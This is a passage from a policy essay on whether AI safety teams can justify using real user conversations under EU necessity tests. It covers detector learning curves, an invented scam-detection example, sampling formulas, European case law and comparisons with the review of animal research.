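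Choosing examples carefully can also reduce the number that people have to label. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises a Google Research project that replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. The experts labelled the cases that the model found hardest, and the model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. However, a developer must search a larger pool of examples to find the hard cases, so using fewer labels does not necessarily mean processing fewer people's data.

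### A protocol for a misuse detector

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before training anything, write down the purpose, the errors that matter and the tolerated rate of each. A misuse detector needs separate limits for missed cases and false flags, because overall accuracy means little when harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The developer should also state the smallest improvement that would justify another batch of real data.

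2. Set aside a small set of real conversations for testing, and never train on them. Include both a random sample of ordinary chats and some known harmful ones, for example from banned accounts.

3. Train on the least intrusive data first, such as synthetic examples and contractors' messages, and keep improving them until further work stops helping. Stopping too early would make real conversations look more useful than they are.

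4. Add real conversations in small batches, for example until there are 250, then 500, then 1,000. Guidance for EU institutions from their own data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly recommends training on a representative sample instead of the full dataset. Near-duplicates should go, since they add intrusion and little information. When half the library in *Case as Judge* consisted of near-duplicates, its score fell from 83.8% to 76.3%.

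5. Repeat the training at each size with different random samples. *CHAIR* (2025), which trained a very small classifier to pick out true answers, ran 50 trials at each size. With only a few training questions, many trials beat the baseline, but a sizeable group fell well below it. A single lucky sample could make a batch seem much more valuable than it was.

6. After each batch, update the curve and check the errors for each group of users. Stop when the gain stays below the limit for two batches in a row, then delete the conversations that the final version does not need.

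Finding enough harmful conversations for the second step is difficult. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest samples posts to find harmful ones. An existing model gives each post a risk score, and riskier posts have a higher chance of entering the sample. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the risk scores don't bias the estimate. Posts with low scores can still enter the sample, so it can reveal harm the model missed. A chatbot company could sample conversations the same way and read far fewer than a purely random search would require.

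Some methods collect data from the users the system is most uncertain about. Shanmugam and colleagues advise against this because, in their tests, it took a large share of the data from a few users. It also worked less well when the starting data left out some users, as it would on a service that keeps gaining new ones.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot company wants to detect romance scams, which make up 100 of every 1,000,000 conversations. It trains three versions of a detector.

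| Training data | Scams caught, of 100 | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 80 | 0.5%, or about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Synthetic plus 1,000 real conversations | 90 | 0.2%, or about 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Synthetic plus 100,000 real conversations | 91 | 0.2%, or about 2,000 | 4.4% |

The first 1,000 real conversations let the company catch ten more scams and avoid 3,000 false flags per million conversations. If volunteers' or contractors' messages could not produce a similar gain, the company has a good argument that it needs those real conversations. Another 99,000 let it catch one more scam per million and do not reduce false flags further, so the gain falls from one extra scam per 100 conversations used to one per 99,000.

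Under the CJEU's comparison rule, catching even one extra scam might favour the largest set. But the company has to prove that the difference is real, and a difference of one scam in 100 could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, a court would probably find that it does not outweigh the use of 99,000 more private conversations.

After 1,000 conversations, a company following the protocol would have tried perhaps 2,000 and then 4,000, seen almost no improvement and stopped long before reaching 100,000.

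A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no scams, since the expected number is 0.1. It would mainly teach the detector what ordinary conversation looks like. That reduces false alarms, and it can also help catch more scams, because a company with fewer false alarms can lower the threshold for flagging.

The averages in the table could hide a higher error rate for some groups. Suppose that 50,000 of the million conversations are in a minority language, and that the detector wrongly flags 2% of those but only 0.2% of the rest. That makes 1,000 false flags in the minority language and 1,900 in the others. The overall rate is only 0.29%, although speakers of the minority language are ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The EDPS advises organisations buying AI systems to ask for both false positive and false negative rates by group. The company may need more data from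 minority-language speakers, even though it has enough from everyone else.

### Using some data to avoid reading more

In the example, training on real data also protects privacy, though people usually think of it as reducing privacy in exchange for better detection. If staff review every flagged conversation, the version trained only on synthetic data exposes about 5,000 innocent conversations per million to a stranger. Training on 1,000 real conversations reduces that to 2,000. The company uses those 1,000 conversations once, and staff review about 3,000 fewer innocent conversations in every million that follow.

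Banks face a similar problem when they look for money laundering. Norway's data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, reports that banks' monitoring systems flag far too many transactions, each of which can lead to a manual investigation. More training data might help, but banks cannot share the transaction records they would need because these contain personal information. The company Finterai has explored federated learning, in which each bank trains on its own records and shares changes to the model instead of the records.

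The argument has limits. The people whose conversations train the detector are mostly not the people it spares from false flags, so one group gives up privacy to protect another's. Real training data would also prevent much less intrusion if a second automated check cleared most false alarms before anyone read the chats. The company should also test whether more realistic synthetic chats would reduce false flags just as well. And the argument doesn't justify the larger dataset, which produces as many false flags as the smaller one.

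### Why size is a poor measure of privacy

A smaller dataset can reveal a lot about the people in it. Ganesh and colleagues could match nearly every record in a collection of handwritten digits to its original, even after reducing the collection to about a fifth of its size. Removing whole records at random lowered this risk about as much as it shrank the dataset, because a deleted record can't be identified. Removing the same details from every record was much less effective, because the remaining details could still be unique. For chats, this suggests that using fewer people's conversations may protect privacy better than trimming everyone's.

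People whose data remain in a smaller dataset may face a higher privacy risk than they did in the full one. Staab and colleagues note that if a developer shrinks the dataset but trains for just as long, the model sees each example more often and is more likely to memorise it. Ganesh and colleagues add that minimisation tends to remove data that resemble the majority, which leaves minorities more exposed. A detector trained on 1,000 conversations therefore needs its own check for leaks. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, scores each reduced dataset on detection and on how much private information another model can infer from it. A safety team could add a similar privacy score to every point on its learning curve.

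### What the experiment cannot settle

Each of these methods requires someone to choose a number, either the tolerated loss or the smallest worthwhile gain. Experiments cannot settle whether catching one more scam justifies using 99,000 conversations, and someone might answer differently if the detector were for planned murders. Fixing the number in advance stops a developer from adjusting it to suit the results, but it does not make the number right. The developer should explain its choice in the written assessment that regulators expect, where others can challenge its reasons.

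Results are also uncertain when a harm is rare, because there are few examples to test on. If a detector catches 90 of 100 test scams, its true catch rate could plausibly be about 83% to 94%. For 91 of 100, the range is about 84% to 95%, so the test provides almost no evidence that the larger dataset helped. Even the improvement from 80 to 90 could be due to chance, depending on which scams each detector caught. If the second detector caught the same 80 scams and ten more, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it caught 20 new ones but missed ten that the first had caught, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

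To measure a 90% catch rate to within one percentage point, the company would need about 3,500 scams. At 100 scams per million conversations, it would have to search about 35 million random conversations to find them. A test precise enough to justify training on the 100,000 conversations could therefore intrude on far more people than the training would. False alarms are much easier to measure. In a random sample of 10,000 ordinary conversations, one detector would wrongly flag about 50 and the other about 20, which is a clear difference. Staff would have to read only the flagged conversations, because an unflagged one cannot be a false alarm.

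A company could use an AI model to label the test conversations so that fewer people read them, as Pinterest does with posts. But small labelling errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose that the model recognises 90% of scams and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless conversations as scams. In a million conversations it would report about 1,090 scams when there were only 100. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

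true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

r is the share of real cases that the model recognises, and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly labels as positive. With the right values, the formula gives the correct count of 100 scams. If the company believed that f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate about 210 scams, so people have to check the positive labels for something this rare.

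Finally, the developer runs the test itself and usually wants a particular answer. Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. It could also put little effort into its synthetic examples or report only the most favourable of several training runs. A regulator could ask for the results of every run and for the same comparison with a second type of model. An outside evaluator could hold the test set and release only the error rates. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer's account of how hard it tried to make the less intrusive version work, unless the evaluator built its own.

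## Is necessity the right test for safety research?

Some critics object to the necessity test itself. Researchers and companies complain that it requires evidence they can get only from the data they are requesting. Privacy groups worry that a company can pass it by describing its purpose generously. The test also arguably misses the main danger, since a developer's need for data doesn't make the data less likely to leak.

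### Risks that nobody has thought of

A safety team cannot prove that a set of conversations contains a new kind of misuse before examining them. Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, make a similar argument about animal experiments, which EU law allows only if the expected benefits justify the harm. If scientists already knew how an experiment would turn out, it would add no knowledge. Medical benefits are even harder to foresee. The cancer drug ipilimumab depended mainly on 433 publications over 46 years, and for most of that research, no one could have promised any particular treatment. Eggel and Grimm propose that reviewers value the knowledge they expect a project to produce and assess its wider benefits afterwards.

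A safety team could likewise state its purpose as finding out what its detectors miss. It would then pass the necessity test more easily than the objection suggests, because invented examples can't include scams that nobody has imagined. Automated summaries such as Clio's would hide a rare pattern, so a random sample of real conversations may be the least intrusive method that works.

The team can also calculate how large a sample it needs. If a kind of misuse occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one example is

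1 − (1 − p)^n

To have about a 95% chance of finding at least one example of misuse that occurs at rate p, a team has to sample about 3/p conversations. That means 30,000 conversations for misuse that occurs once in 10,000, and three million for misuse that occurs once in a million. The team would still have to recognise the example. But to use the formula, the team has to state how rare a problem it is looking for, and a regulator can then ask whether that problem is serious enough to justify the search.

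Unknown risks cannot justify keeping everything indefinitely. Eggel and Grimm acknowledge that nobody can be certain an experiment will never help anyone, even in 500 years. Nobody can be certain of that about a chat log either, so a rule that allowed keeping data because it might someday be useful would allow keeping every log.

### Does less data mean less safety?

*GDPR & AI*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that limiting the size of datasets can "directly compromise AI performance, safety, quality and fairness". It cites no study for the claim about safety. Its one concrete example is a filter that was supposed to remove an identifier but also removed coordinates that a model needed to learn geometry. This is a good reason to test filters, but the example shows damage to the model's quality rather than its safety.

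The claim about safety is sometimes true. For instance, a detector may need more conversations in a minority language to stop wrongly flagging its speakers. But a company can measure such effects, and extra data can pass the necessity test if they help enough.

The paper accepts that data minimisation does not always mean using small datasets. More radically, it proposes that regulators treat building a general-purpose model as a sufficient purpose in itself. Almost any text could help with that, so almost all personal data would count as necessary.

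### Duties to protect victims

European states have a duty to protect people from serious harm as well as from intrusion. The best-known online example is the European Court of Human Rights' *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). In March 1999 someone posted an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It linked to his picture and claimed he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. A man replied, offering to meet him. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had posted the advertisement, and the Finnish courts had no power to order disclosure, because the law allowed it only for certain offences.

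The judges held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. Making the act a crime had little deterrent effect if the police could not identify the offender, and a claim for damages against the provider was not enough. Internet users' privacy was important but "must yield on occasion" to preventing crime and protecting others.

This case gives AI developers limited support. The duty falls on the state, so it does not give a company permission to use anyone's data. The duty also must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The police wanted one person's identity after a specific crime, whereas a developer usually wants messages from many innocent people. Finland's mistake was to make confidentiality absolute for this kind of offence. A necessity test would probably have allowed the disclosure, since the police had no obvious alternative.

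*K.U.* is therefore a better argument against the gaps around Article 9 GDPR, such as the lack of an EU law that lets developers train suicide detectors on health data. The judges in *K.U.* considered it the legislature's job to provide a framework for reconciling competing rights. They would not necessarily require a law on training detectors, because a state can protect people in other ways.

In a 2020 judgment reproduced by Lexploria, the CJEU considered whether duties to victims can justify mass data collection. Belgium's law required telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications, partly to help the state prevent and punish child sexual abuse. The CJEU cited *K.U.* and accepted that states have such duties. But it held that these duties could not justify storing traffic and location data about practically everyone, without at least an indirect link between those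 people and the crimes. States could order targeted storage, limited to certain people or places, for example. A serious threat to national security could justify storing everyone's data for a limited time, if a court or independent body could review the decision.

The judgment concerned storage ordered by governments, so it does not directly govern a company that keeps chats for its own detector. But its reasoning suggests an answer to the complaint that necessity tests cause dangerous delay. A company that discovers a new scam could immediately preserve conversations from the suspected accounts, set a deletion date, and compare the alternatives afterwards. It would have a much weaker case for preserving everyone else's conversations.

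### When "safety" means product improvement

The opposite objection is that the test is too lax, because the developer defines the purpose, chooses the alternatives and reports the results. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises how the purpose is defined in *Assessment of the first draft*, its paper on an early Council text of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi argues that training an AI system is not a purpose in itself, because training cannot be separated from the system's eventual use. It also warns that a wider definition of scientific research would let companies present commercial data reuse, including AI development, as research.

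EDRi was writing about AI in general, but "safety" is just as easy to stretch. Studying why a refusal classifier blocks chemistry students is safety work, but it also improves the product. A company could use a dataset collected to find scammers to train a model that spots customers who share passwords, or one that keeps lonely users talking longer. If the company had described its purpose as "trust and safety", it might claim that this covered all of these uses.

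Courts do not have to accept such a label, and the CJEU did not let Meta rely on the words "network security" alone. But few assessments reach a court, and many will stay in a company's files unless a regulator asks for them.

A company could make its claim more credible by accepting a technical ban on using the data for anything else. EDRi proposes strict limits of this kind, including short storage periods and a ban on reuse or AI training, when companies access people's devices without consent for security purposes. A complete ban on training would prevent a misuse team from using real conversations to build a detector, so the team would need permission to train one named tool and nothing else. Such limits would matter more if the Council's 2026 position on AI development became law.

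A narrow purpose and a ban on reuse would deal with much of this objection, but someone other than the developer would still have to check the developer's comparison of alternatives.

### Data that are necessary but badly kept

*I v. Finland* (2008), a European Court of Human Rights case, was brought by a woman with HIV who worked at the hospital that treated her. She did not dispute that the hospital could collect and store her medical records. But staff who were not involved in her treatment could read them, and the system recorded only the last five times a file was viewed. When colleagues hinted that they knew her diagnosis, she could not prove that any of them had looked. The court found a violation because the hospital had not protected the records properly, and it held that a right to claim compensation afterwards was not enough.

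The risk of a leak also grows with the number of copies. Suppose that each organisation holding a dangerous file has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. One organisation that keeps the file for five years has about a 10% chance of leaking it. If ten organisations keep it for five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. All ten might honestly pass a necessity test, because each would be judged on its own need.

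For personal data, courts have taken storage into account. The European Court of Human Rights' *Factsheet* (2019) describes a case in which the judges objected to the UK indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people it had not convicted.

The CJEU went further in a 2024 case about France's online copyright authority (EDRi, *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, 2025). An earlier judgment had seemed to rule out storing everyone's IP addresses to investigate minor crimes (Verfassungsblog, 2024), but the CJEU did not read it that way. It required a "genuinely watertight separation" between different kinds of data, so that nobody could combine them in storage (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Careful storage can therefore help make a use of data lawful.

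But it cannot replace the necessity test. In its 2020 judgment, the CJEU treated storing data as an intrusion whether or not anyone later used it, so even a perfectly secure archive of private chats would need a justification.

The objection is stronger for hazardous data that identify no one, because the GDPR's rules on security and storage do not apply to them. Ten laboratories might each need the same virus measurements, but the public would be safer if they all used one secure copy. Under the old US framework for pathogen research, reviewers considered safer alternatives but still judged projects one at a time.

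### How the EU reviews animal research

Scientists who experiment on animals also have to justify their methods, but someone else checks their reasons before they begin. The European Union's Directive 2010/63 requires them to follow three principles. Replacement means using a "scientifically satisfactory" method without live animals wherever possible. Reduction means using as few animals as the project allows, and refinement means causing them as little suffering as possible. For a safety team, the rough equivalents would be invented conversations, smaller samples and safeguards such as early deletion.

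It is easier for an alternative to be "scientifically satisfactory" than to meet the CJEU's standard of working "just as effectively". Under the "scientifically satisfactory" test, a slightly better detector would not justify using real messages.

The Directive also forbids an animal experiment if EU law recognises another way to get the result, and an EU laboratory coordinates the testing of new methods. Researchers who want to use animals therefore aren't the only ones who decide which alternatives work. A public body could do something similar for safety data by testing sets of invented scam or self-harm conversations and listing the detectors they are good enough for. A developer that wanted real conversations for a listed detector would have to explain why its case was different.

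Before an animal project starts, the responsible authority must weigh the expected benefits against the harm. The evaluation must be impartial, but the authority can decide whether to consult outsiders. Authorisation lasts at most five years. The authority must assess projects again afterwards if they involve primates or severe suffering. Governments publish anonymous summaries in plain language.

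### What review would add for safety data

Reviewers rarely reject an animal experiment. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite data showing no rejections in several countries, including France, Germany and Spain. One innocent explanation is that researchers know the rules and design their projects to comply. Research on people also has high approval rates, but Azilagbetor and colleagues consider them more troubling for animals, which cannot refuse to take part. Chatbot users are between these two cases, because they may be able to object if they know about the research.

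Reviewers may also approve projects without enough information. *Approved Ambiguities* (Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 randomly chosen Swedish applications from 2020. The committees gave all of them the maximum five-year approval, although almost a third did not mention harm to the animals in the main technical section. Only one mentioned how likely the project was to achieve its benefits. Another presented anaesthetising mice as a refinement, although the procedure planned for them is never allowed on conscious animals.

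Review can still improve projects. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes an earlier study which found that Swedish committees approved 18.1% of applications only after changes, mostly refinements. Reviewers of safety data might likewise rarely refuse a project but often shorten the storage period, remove details or limit who can read the conversations. Such changes would be useful because a developer can pass the necessity test and still store the data badly.

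To avoid the kind of failure the Swedish results suggest, reviewers of safety data should not consider an application until it includes error rates for each alternative and a plan for storing and deleting the data. They could publish their reasons, as Azilagbetor and colleagues propose for animal research, but withhold details that would help attackers.

It is harder to tell whether review reduces the amount of data researchers use. Understanding Animal Research's *EU-wide animal research statistics, 2022* reports that scientists in the EU and Norway used about 9.2 million animals that year, 8.3% fewer than in 2021. Part of the drop came from fewer regulatory tests, and one year's figures cannot show what the Directive achieved.

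### Delay and small research groups

The Directive gives authorities 40 working days to decide, with up to 15 more for complex projects. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) shows that the share of decisions taking more than 40 days fell from 33% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. In 2022, Slovenia exceeded 40 days in 92% of cases, while five countries never did. The EU and Norway had 363 bodies evaluating projects, and the Commission warns that those with few applications gain little experience. One specialist body for safety data would probably work better than hundreds of local committees.

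Forty working days is about eight weeks, a long time in fraud detection. In the earlier invented example, training on 1,000 real conversations let a detector catch ten more scams per million conversations. On a service with a million conversations a day, an eight-week wait would let about 560 more scams through. Reviewers could avoid much of this delay by approving a whole programme for a year, with a limit on the number of conversations, and by allowing a small pilot while they consider the rest.

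Small research groups would find review harder than large companies would. A company has lawyers and already holds the conversations, while a team of three may have neither a lawyer nor a secure server. If every project needed both, the companies might be the only ones able to study their products. Fees could have the same effect, including under the UK's planned scheme for authorised testers.

The Directive requires every organisation that uses animals to have an animal-welfare body, but governments can let small organisations do that body's work by other means. Small safety groups could similarly share a review committee and a secure computer. Work on invented conversations that contain nothing hazardous would need no review, and a few hundred donated conversations might need only a short form. A small team that wanted a million private chats should face the same scrutiny as a large company,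 because a leak would do just as much harm.

Independent approval might even help small groups get data. A company can currently refuse an outside researcher's request by saying it must protect its users' privacy. That reason would be less convincing if an independent body had already approved the project and its security. The company could still refuse, though, unless the law gave approved researchers a right of access.
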